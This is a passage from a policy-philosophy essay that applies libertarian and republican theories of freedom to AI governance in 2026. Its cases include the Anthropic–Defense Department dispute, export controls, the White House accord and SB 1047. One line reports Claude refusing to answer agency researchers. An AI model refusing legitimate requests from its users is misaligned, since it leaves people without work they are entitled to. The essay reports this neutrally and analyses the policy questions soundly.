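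Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the treaty, but they expect more authoritarianism without it, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. If they are right, a republican could accept the treaty as the lesser danger. Negotiators could still reduce the arbitrary power within it by publishing grounds for refusing a run, setting a deadline for decisions, letting an independent tribunal overrule both inspectors and the council, and ending the treaty after ten years unless its members renewed it. The draft already has one such safeguard, since the technical body's head can change a training threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A republican who doubts that uncontrolled superintelligence is the greater danger should oppose the treaty unless the other changes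 are made.

### People bound without a vote

Most countries would have no vote on the council, and those that stayed outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from its members. Chinese companies already face a similar problem with American export licences. A company such as Alibaba or Tencent needs Washington's approval to buy the chips, though neither it nor its customers can vote there, and then Beijing's approval to bring them into mainland China. By November 2026 the US had approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, but around 600,000 of the chips were still in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

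This is an easy case for libertarian theory, because the rights Nozick defends belong to people regardless of nationality, and Mill thought that restrictions on trade could violate the buyer's liberty. Both governments interfere with the buyer, and each has to justify its interference.

Foreign buyers are a harder case for republicans. Pettit's democratic standard gives citizens an equal share of control over their own state, so an American licensing system could meet it while giving a Chinese engineer no control. Because the US government is stopping a willing private seller, it can't defend the system by saying that it is only declining to trade and does not govern the engineer. That defence might work if the government owned the chips. Its rules also apply to the chips after export. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that a presumption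 of denial still applies to transfers within China, so a company in Shanghai that wants to transfer its H200s to a neighbouring firm needs an American official's permission and should expect a refusal.

Lovett's standard requires public rules that officials can't bend, and such rules can protect foreigners even though they can't vote in American elections. Congress could let foreign buyers apply for licences themselves, receive reasons for decisions and appeal to a court. Those rights would limit what the bureau could do to a particular buyer, but Congress could still change the rules without her consent. A treaty could partly solve that problem by requiring notice of changes and letting an arbitrator from a third country hear complaints. But the buyer would have to rely on her own government to negotiate for her, and a buyer in China has little control over that.

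Buyers can also become less dependent on American officials by finding other suppliers. China is encouraging its technology companies to buy domestic chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that regulators considered allowing H200 imports only for companies that also invested in Chinese chips. A company that can run its models on Huawei's chips has less to fear if American officials refuse an export licence, but it then has more reason to stay on good terms with the Chinese government.

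## Applying both tests where the law does little

In December 2026 an American developer still needed no licence to train a large model or release it in the United States, which libertarians can welcome. But the developer may sell to a government that can punish her for her terms of sale, and her customers may build their businesses on a model she can withdraw. Light regulation can leave both officials and companies with considerable power, which the two tests judge differently.

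### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that the companies promised. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems found. The government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to write the standards themselves.

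Under the accord, no official can block a model. If a board ignores its auditor, nobody can fine the company for breaking its promise, whereas the Illinois attorney general will be able to enforce that state's audit law. The accord also gives the public no way to appeal a board's decision.

A libertarian has almost nothing to object to, as long as the companies were free to refuse. The republican answer is less obvious, because Pettit doesn't insist on a law in every case. He accepts that social norms, or the prospect of losing others' esteem, may be enough to stop the powerful from using some of their powers. A moral promise could therefore protect the public if breaking it would seriously harm the company.

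But shame works only if outsiders learn about the breach, and under the accord the auditor reports to the company's own board. If signatories also had to publish each auditor's findings, the promise would restrain them more, and a company could still decline to sign. As it stands, the accord passes the libertarian test and does little to meet the republican one.

An executive order issued the same day directed officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November. The definition would not restrict anyone unless Congress or an agency later attached duties to it.

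### The president as guardrail

Two weeks before the signing, Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, saying that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A libertarian may like the rejection of guardrails, because a president who makes no rules for AI interferes with nobody. But a libertarian should hesitate over relying on the president's own judgement, because he could later decide to interfere.

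A republican would object to the remark for the same reason as to praise for the kind master. A strong president can interfere with little trouble or risk, so *c* is low in Ingham and Lovett's model. Intelligence might keep him from wanting to interfere in harmless cases, but a clever president can still want to silence a critic, and his successor may be neither clever nor restrained.

The remark was a boast that did not describe American law, which lets courts overrule a president's subordinates. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic tested how well courts do this.

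### The Defense Department and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Department did with the model.

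On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. When the deadline came, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March.

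Libertarians can judge these measures separately. A buyer who stops buying coerces nobody, and Anthropic had offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Compelling a company to sell is plainly interference, and so is the ban on contractors, which would have stopped a cloud company with one military contract from renting computers to Anthropic for civilian work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others on the *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

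A republican looks at what restrained Hegseth. Congress put safeguards into the first statute, Section 3252. The secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to congressional committees. The Department's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

Judge Rita Lin found that Hegseth had announced his decision before anyone wrote the assessment. The four-page assessment appeared one business day later and came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract to say "we are very close here".

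On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a chance to respond beforehand, and violated the statute. She added that the Department could choose any AI supplier it liked. By then a preliminary order had blocked the designation for more than five months. The order and the ruling are strong evidence against the claim that nobody could check the secretary.

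On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas this act covers risks from "any person". The majority therefore needed no evidence of hostile intent. It also held that the Department's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand was harmless, and that the order responded to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy.

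Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court asked only whether the secretary's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The evidence included one incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at an agency. Lin had given this incident little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under both statutes.

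The designation that survived is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It lets the Department keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts, but contractors may still deal with Anthropic elsewhere. Many libertarians could accept this as a condition a buyer sets for its suppliers. A republican has more reason to object, because the secretary can exclude an American company over its terms of use without hearing from it first. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests the ruling could affect other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

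Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it complains that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That is a republican complaint in almost Pettit's words, though it exaggerates, since a court did review the decision. That review is a weak check mainly because it is so deferential, and having two statutes weakens it further because the government "only had to win once" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

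The harm may also extend beyond one company. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, partly because it saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A republican would also count the effect on other suppliers, who saw what happened and may now hesitate to disagree with the Department in public.

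The government also has a republican argument. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said that Anthropic had expected the Department to call for permission if it ever needed an exception.

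The argument is serious, because an army that answers to voters should not also have to answer to a company. But the Department could end this dependence by changing supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many to choose from. The argument supports keeping Claude out of weapons systems, but not punishing contractors for unrelated trade with Anthropic.

On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply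 Chain Risk*, 2026).

The dispute also bears on whether the White House accord was voluntary. Anthropic signed it four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit. The timing doesn't prove that anyone pressed it to sign, and it may have wanted the accord anyway. But in February Trump had threatened it with "the Full Power of the Presidency" if it was unhelpful while agencies phased out its products. Every company at the signing knew what had happened to Anthropic when it refused the government's terms. Libertarians who approve of voluntary agreements should want to know what the companies thought would happen if they refused to sign.

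### OpenAI and Cursor

Private companies can also decide who gets to use AI. Cursor is a coding tool that lets users choose among models from several developers. It was bought by SpaceX, which competes with OpenAI because it owns the developer of the Grok models. After the purchase, OpenAI said on 28 August 2026 that it intended to stop providing its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

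OpenAI needed nobody's approval. Cursor could sue if OpenAI broke a contract, or complain to the competition authorities if it thought OpenAI was abusing its market position. The programmers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor were in a weaker position because OpenAI's agreement was with Cursor, not with them.

Libertarians reply that a company withholding its own product coerces nobody. OpenAI did not touch Cursor's computers or stop anyone else from selling it a model. Cursor still had every option it would have had if OpenAI had never existed. Cursor's customers could leave too, and eleven weeks' notice gave them time. On Nozick's view, forcing OpenAI to sell would violate its rights, as forcing Anthropic to supply the military would have. People who defended Anthropic's refusal but condemn OpenAI's need to explain how the two differ.

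A republican can try to do so by pointing to dependence, but it isn't clear that OpenAI removed an option Cursor was entitled to. Pettit reports that Kolodny defines interference as invading someone's body or property, or leaving her with worse choices than she is entitled to, and Pettit considers this close to his own view. By that definition, OpenAI interfered only if Cursor was entitled to keep its access, for example under a contract.

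Pettit also distinguishes between deferring to someone because they have the power to interfere and deferring because you hope for a favour. A start-up that flatters OpenAI to get early access to a new model wants a favour. A different start-up might build its whole product around OpenAI's models and keep quiet about their faults because losing access would ruin it. Its staff are much closer to Pettit's worker, who may speak freely only while the employer allows it.

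The Cursor decision is a fairly weak case of domination. Cursor's users could use other models in the same tool, and access to one company's coding model is hardly a basic liberty. The republican argument would be much stronger if one developer's model were so far ahead that programmers could not keep their jobs without it.

### When customers can leave

Republicans usually respond to dependence with rules and rights of appeal. In *Exit Left* (2017), the political theorist Robert Taylor defends exit as another remedy. He argues that people are hard to dominate when they can afford to leave a marriage, job or local government and have somewhere good to go. In a perfectly competitive market, no seller could impose its will on a customer, because the customer could buy the same thing elsewhere. Real markets fall short, so Taylor wants the state to promote competition and help people with the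 costs of leaving.

Suppose a start-up would have to spend $200,000 to move its product from OpenAI's models to a competitor's equally good models. OpenAI could then raise its prices, or make its service worse, by almost $200,000 in total before the start-up gained anything by leaving. If common technical standards cut the cost of moving to $20,000, OpenAI's power over the start-up would shrink to about a tenth of what it was, without any official having to review OpenAI's decisions.

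A customer also has no alternative if the other developers would follow OpenAI in refusing her. Open-weight models offer the most secure alternative, since a developer cannot take back a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

Taylor and the libertarian both have reason to oppose licences that keep new suppliers out, but they disagree about what else the state may do. On Nozick's view, breaking up a dominant developer or taxing people to pay for somebody else's exit would violate property rights. Taylor cares about markets because they can reduce domination, so he can support intervention where they don't.

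This seems a better remedy for Cursor's users than a right to make OpenAI explain itself. Under a general duty to serve every customer, an official would have to decide which refusals were reasonable, and a company that wanted to refuse the military would need that official's permission.

### Who may use Astra's cyber functions

Exit helps less when the product is dangerous. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after deciding that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI limited the full functions to a small group of selected testers and said it planned to widen access.

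OpenAI decides who joins that group. No American statute tells it what criteria to use or gives a rejected applicant an appeal.

A libertarian can defend this even more easily than the Cursor decision. The excluded customers never had the functions, so OpenAI took nothing from them, and it may be preventing serious harm to other people. It also acted without an official's order, as many libertarians would like developers to do on safety. An excluded security firm is still free to use another developer's model or build its own tools.

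Under Pettit's theory, the rejected applicant has little to complain about at first, because OpenAI does not interfere with some people by making an offer to others. That could change if attackers obtained a similar model elsewhere, because a hospital might then need Astra's full functions to find weaknesses in its network before the attackers did. OpenAI could then decide which hospitals had a good defence, and hospital managers would have reason to stay on friendly terms with the company.

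More competition would help the hospital, but it could also help the attackers. If ten developers offered the same functions, an attacker would need to deceive only the most careless of them. An open-weight version would end every hospital's dependence on OpenAI's goodwill, but no one could then refuse it to a criminal. A republican who accepts that the danger is real therefore has reason to keep some gatekeeper and limit its discretion. Published criteria, a reason for each refusal and a quick review by someone outside OpenAI would largely achieve this. Giving the choice to an official with no criteria would change the gatekeeper without limiting its discretion.

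### Hoping that companies behave well

People who never use Astra also depend on OpenAI, because they might be harmed if it gave the functions to the wrong people. OpenAI was free to restrict Astra and almost as free not to. Most of the people a cyberattack would harm are not OpenAI's customers, so they could not take their business elsewhere.

In *Innovation and Domination*, Maas makes the general argument that self-regulation may improve a company's behaviour but does not change the imbalance of power between the company and the public. Companies that favour self-regulation appeal to a freedom to innovate, which Maas traces to non-interference and Mill's harm principle. Those who want outside regulation fear arbitrary power, because even if a company treats the public well, the public can only hope that this continues.

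Maas's argument also applies to the White House accord. The companies made their promises in a public document, which makes breaking them more embarrassing, but they still choose the auditors and set the standards. A libertarian could reply that liability law already gives companies a reason to be careful, which is partly right because a court can order compensation whether or not the company agrees. But liability works badly when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, or when nobody can prove whose model an attacker used.

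Mill also gives little support for leaving everything to the companies. His harm principle requires a definite risk, and a developer that calls its own model a critical cyber risk has supplied some evidence of one. A follower of Mill could therefore support a legal duty to keep such functions from the general public while objecting to rules for harmless models.

Maas suggests looking for regulation that makes the public less vulnerable while leaving companies some autonomy. For Astra, a law could let OpenAI decide what to build and whom to serve, but require it to publish its criteria for cyber access and notify an outside body before relaxing them. Most libertarians who accept the harm principle could tolerate the law if that body could only object in public. If the body could forbid the change, the public would depend less on OpenAI's goodwill, but OpenAI would need a licence for that one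 decision, and republicans would have to check the body's power too.

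## Telling the two objections apart in policy arguments

Critics of AI controls seldom say which theory of freedom they hold. "Developers shouldn't need an official's permission" could come from a libertarian, who objects to having to ask, or from a republican, who objects that the official can decide however he likes. Many critics mean both, so it makes more sense to classify their claims than the critics themselves.

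### Four questions

| Question about the objection | If it is libertarian | If it is republican |
|---|---|---|
| Would it survive if the rule were democratic, published and appealable? | Yes | Mostly not |
| Would it lapse if officials promised never to use the power? | Largely, if the promise were credible | No |
| Does it apply equally to a private company? | Only to force, fraud or broken contracts | Yes, if the company has similar power |
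| Does it apply to a fixed rule that leaves no discretion? | Yes | Only if the rule gives someone else arbitrary power, or those it binds have no control over it |

A writer who cares more about control than the amount of regulation will accept a strong regulator that others can overrule. Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, quotes Alex Chalmers, who states this view clearly: "Freedom has never depended on power being small". Chalmers thinks freedom depends on power answering to more than one authority at a time.

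The question about promises works best for powers that officials hold in reserve, such as a switch that can turn off chips. Even if an official promised to approve every licence, developers would still have to apply, so a libertarian would still have a small complaint. A republican gives no weight to good intentions in either case. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) rejects "AI dictators, benevolent or otherwise", which is a republican objection because it includes benevolent dictators. The same passage opposes a future in which only the government and a few laboratories have advanced AI, so its objection applies to companies too.

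A critic's silence about companies proves little, because someone writing about a bill may just be keeping to the subject. Asking the critic directly is better.

### Hayek's definition of liberty

The economist Friedrich Hayek, whom many libertarians claim as their own, made the two objections easy to confuse. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he described freedom as "independence of the arbitrary will of another", an old phrase that Pettit could also have used to describe republican freedom.

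Hayek's idea was narrower than Pettit's, though. He thought people who obey general laws that apply to everyone alike are not obeying another person's will. A licence guaranteed to every qualified applicant fits this idea much better than one an official may refuse, so a follower of Hayek will often answer the question about fixed rules as a republican would. But Hayek did not think people had to control the laws to be free under them. He also thought a seller who refuses to deal usually coerces nobody, unless he controls something others can't live without, such as the only spring in an oasis.

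Hayek also valued freedom because he thought nobody can predict who will discover something useful, so a society that lets people experiment will learn more than one that plans. His book combines a complaint about arbitrary will, a defence of leaving people alone and a prediction about progress. Anyone who learned about liberty from Hayek can easily shift from one to another.

### Right-to-compute advocacy

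The Mackinac Center says access to computing is "not a privilege to be granted by the government". The same words appear in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), whose author, Taylor Barkley, works for the Abundance Institute. The Mackinac Center also quotes Barkley and his colleague Bryce Chinault, so the three institutes are making one argument.

The phrase could express a republican objection, because a person whose freedom is a privilege can lose it whenever whoever granted it changes their mind. Barkley strengthens this impression by warning that compute thresholds and similar rules give agencies "sweeping discretion to determine who may access computational power".

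Barkley's main objection, however, is to interference. If a state replaced all such rules with a fixed cap of 10^26 operations that no official could change or waive, he would presumably still object despite the lack of discretion, because he wants the law to punish harmful conduct and leave general capability alone. The right he favours would also apply to a city's published and democratically enacted ordinance.

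The complaint about discretion also doesn't fit Barkley's example very well. He cites Executive Order 14110, which let the commerce secretary update the reporting threshold but didn't require anyone to get approval before training a model.

Barkley and Chinault praise the freedom to innovate "without first seeking permission from the state". A programmer who builds a product on OpenAI's models also needs OpenAI's permission, and a right to compute would not change that. *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter from ALEC's lobbying affiliate, ALEC Action, objects to making citizens "petition agency bureaucrats". This objection sounds republican, but the letter's remedy is to make the government justify any new regulation, including one that gives officials no discretion.

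Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) similarly recommends making the government justify regulating "any form of computation", which would include regulation by a fixed rule. But the playbook requires only a "legitimate interest", which is much easier to show than the compelling interest that Montana's act requires.

Morabito's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) recommends "permissionless innovation" to state legislators and opposes mandatory licences, compulsory audits and outright bans. A ban can leave officials with no discretion, so this objection is libertarian as well.

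One of the toolkit's own proposals would give officials new discretion. An Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in the state attorney general's office, would grant companies "regulatory mitigation agreements", temporary exemptions from state rules while they test new ideas. A libertarian will usually welcome an exemption, but a republican will ask why one company got it and a competitor didn't, and whether companies now have a reason to flatter the office. Morabito's summary gives no criteria for choosing which companies get an agreement. Exempting every company that met published conditions, and letting those turned away appeal, would address most of the republican's worry.

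### The letters about SB 1047

In the debate over California's SB 1047, the bill's author and its opponents answered one another unusually directly in public. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut down any copies they still controlled. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May (Fortune, 2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an amended version that September.

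Most of the opposition to SB 1047 concerned what the bill required. In its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), the National Venture Capital Association objected to regulating AI technology broadly and to "excessively harsh penalties", including fines of up to 30% of a model's development cost for repeat violations. Such fines would be just as large after a fair trial under precise rules, so the objection to them is about interference. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* argued that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. That objection would apply even if the regulator were perfectly accountable.

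Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, argued that a threshold of 10^26 operations might not reflect the risks of future models. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that recent amendments would let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, change the threshold starting in 2027. A month later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a different kind of complaint, that this gave the Division "far too much unchecked discretion".

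Because the number might be wrong, Wiener had given officials the power to change it. Critics use "arbitrary" both for a number chosen without a good reason and for a power that nobody checks. Taking the power away would bring back the original problem, because a fixed number goes out of date. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computation used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate, a developer using 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about 20 months. California's later law, SB 53, avoids both problems by letting a state department recommend a new definition that only the legislature can adopt.

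The complaint about the Division was republican, since requiring the legislature to vote on every change would have resolved it. Such votes would not have won over Andreessen Horowitz, which also opposed the bill's mandatory audits, new liability, and requirement that developers certify risks under penalty of perjury.

Andreessen Horowitz also warned that start-ups "may suddenly lose access" to a model if the attorney general had it shut down. The attorney general would have needed a court order, but a developer can withdraw a model without one, as OpenAI set out to do with Cursor. Anyone who objects to depending on someone else's decisions should worry at least as much about the developer.

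### Answering that the burden is light

Supporters of regulation confuse the objections too. Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch" approach and pointed out that it required no licence and would not apply to start-ups. These are good replies to a libertarian who fears a heavy burden. But they would not answer the complaint about the Division, because officials can have unchecked power even over a light duty, and can use it to make the duty heavier. Officials with such power could also deny a critic a licence that is free and takes ten minutes to get.

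Wiener wrote his letter before Andreessen Horowitz made that complaint, so it would be a mistake to repeat his points in reply to it. But the letter does contain the start of a better answer. It said the Division would have to take account of the latest science and of advice from academics, the industry and open-source developers. If he described the amendments correctly, Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to say that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on the process. Officials could still consider the advice and reject it, though, so the firm was right to want a stronger check.

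Wiener made a republican argument of his own. The large laboratories had already promised to test their models, but he wanted to make testing a legal duty because their promises might change "as companies change leadership". His reasoning that the public shouldn't have to rely on a company's goodwill also supports the companies' complaint about having to rely on the Division's goodwill.

### Howard on centralised control

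Jeremy Howard of fast.ai wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), one of the most widely known essays against licensing AI models, in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. He warned of an "undemocratic licensing board having the final say" over who could build them. The word "undemocratic" suggests that he would object less to a board the public controlled.

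Howard's remarks about companies support this republican reading. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the full model inside a few companies and give everyone else a restricted service. Those companies could then "shape what people believe" and censor whatever they pleased. Six weeks earlier, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had similarly argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

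Howard also accepts a good deal of interference. He supports rules for high-risk uses and compulsory disclosure, and would require safety checks and audits before anyone connected AI to some kinds of sensitive infrastructure. This last requirement comes close to a licence, so he can't be rejecting permission requirements in principle.

A republican would oppose a fixed ban on publishing model weights, even though it would leave officials no discretion, because it would give the companies holding the full models more power over everybody else. A libertarian would oppose the same ban because it stops a developer from publishing her own work. An objection to a fixed rule could therefore be either republican or libertarian, and one has to look at the reason for it to tell which.

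One of Howard's arguments is closer to Mill. He says developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. He concludes that the law should regulate use. This argument is less convincing when developers train a model by letting it act on real computers, because they are using it before training is finished.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open weights. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue mainly that these policies work badly. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. If many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. And when only a few companies can build the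 best models, only their researchers have the access that safety work needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds that don't depend on results. They write that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit freedom based on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A vote and an appeal would not answer this objection, because a majority can hold a controversial belief. A fixed cap would not answer it either. The objection therefore belongs with the libertarian demand that the state justify its restrictions.

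Narayanan and Kapoor's position is much milder than Nozick's. They think that licences restrict freedom but that public funding for defences against AI risks does not. Nozick would say that the taxes that pay for those defences restrict freedom too. Their principle would also permit licensing if the evidence of danger were too strong for a reasonable person to reject.

It is hard to decide what reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by pursuing goals nobody intended, the most speculative risk they discuss. Someone who takes the risk seriously can reply that it is also controversial to believe it is small enough to leave unregulated, and that the public has to live with the result. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that failing to restrict developers is different from restricting them, but that relies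 on the libertarian presumption in favour of leaving people alone.

Still, the principle seems to have influenced the debate over California's SB 1047. Narayanan and Kapoor say that some of the bill's opponents were self-interested companies, but that in their experience, many of the scholars and other advocates who opposed it thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* separates the objections more clearly. It lists three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal democratic processes, for instance through an emergency declaration. If Congress enacted a licence for AI models after a full debate, the licence wouldn't bypass democratic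 processes, but it would still restrict developers before anyone had demonstrated harm, and because of what criminals might do.

Kapoor and Narayanan call US export controls on chips a "modest intervention", because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. That may be a fair judgement of how restrictive the controls are. But it doesn't address the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued without public comment, which lets it refuse exporters who meet every published condition.

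### Claims about innovation

Nearly all these critics also predict that controls will slow innovation. Morabito expects red tape and barriers to new companies. The Mackinac Center expects states with a right to compute to gain a competitive advantage. Andreessen Horowitz warned that Chinese companies were catching up with American ones. The R Street Institute's coalition thought businesses might leave California.

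These predictions may be good reasons to reject a policy, but they are not part of either objection. For example, a cut in research grants could slow innovation without interfering with anyone or giving anyone arbitrary power, and a government that forced every university to train AI models might speed up innovation while interfering a great deal with the universities.

One way to separate the claims is to imagine a free licence that an agency grants or refuses within an hour. It would hardly slow anyone down, but a libertarian would still object to having to apply, and a republican would still object if the agency could refuse without a reason.

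A dispute about innovation is mostly about facts, unlike a dispute about the meaning of freedom. Wiener said SB 1047 could not affect start-ups, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several start-ups it funded had raised well over that amount to pay for training. But the threshold applied to each model separately, and a company can spend its money on several, so the fundraising figures don't show how many start-ups the bill would have covered.

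Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out that the bill covered fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever it cost. At Sastry and colleagues' estimate of $100 million or more for 10^26 operations, fine-tuning on this scale would cost about $30 million or more, which few start-ups could afford. The firm's stronger argument was that the bill also covered modified copies of large models, with no minimum computation or cost.

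Claims that a control can't work are also about consequences. Howard argued that people could evade limits on training compute by pooling their gaming computers over the internet. If he is right, even someone who doesn't care about developers' freedom has no reason to support the limits.

### Remedies that miss the complaint

A legislature that mistakes one objection for the other will offer the wrong remedy. Suppose a company in Montana complains that officials can block its work whenever they like, and legislators reply that the state has a right-to-compute act. The act might protect the company from a vague state permit requirement. But it would not stop federal officials from refusing the company a licence to sell advanced chips to China, the defence secretary from excluding it from military contracts, or another company from withdrawing a model that its product relies on.

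The opposite mistake is to offer better procedures to someone who rejects the requirement itself. Suppose Congress required a licence for large training runs, then tried to satisfy critics by adding an independent appeals board that had to decide within thirty days. Barkley and Chinault would have no reason to drop their objection, because every developer would still have to seek permission. The board could be well worth having for developers who need a licence, but Congress shouldn't expect it to end libertarian opposition.

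Processing licence applications faster would help developers who complain of delay, but they would still need a licence, and officials would still have discretion. Abolishing the licence would not be enough for Howard if a few companies still kept the best models to themselves. He also wants governments to support open-source models.

Legislators can find out what a witness objects to by proposing amendments at the hearing. They could ask whether the witness would support the bill if rejected applicants could go to court, or if only the legislature could change the threshold. They could also ask whether a cloud company should have to give reasons when it drops a customer. Some witnesses will answer tactically, since a company may find it more respectable to complain about unchecked power than about cost. If the company still opposes the bill after the legislature removes officials' discretion,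 and can't name another check it wants, unchecked power was not its main objection.
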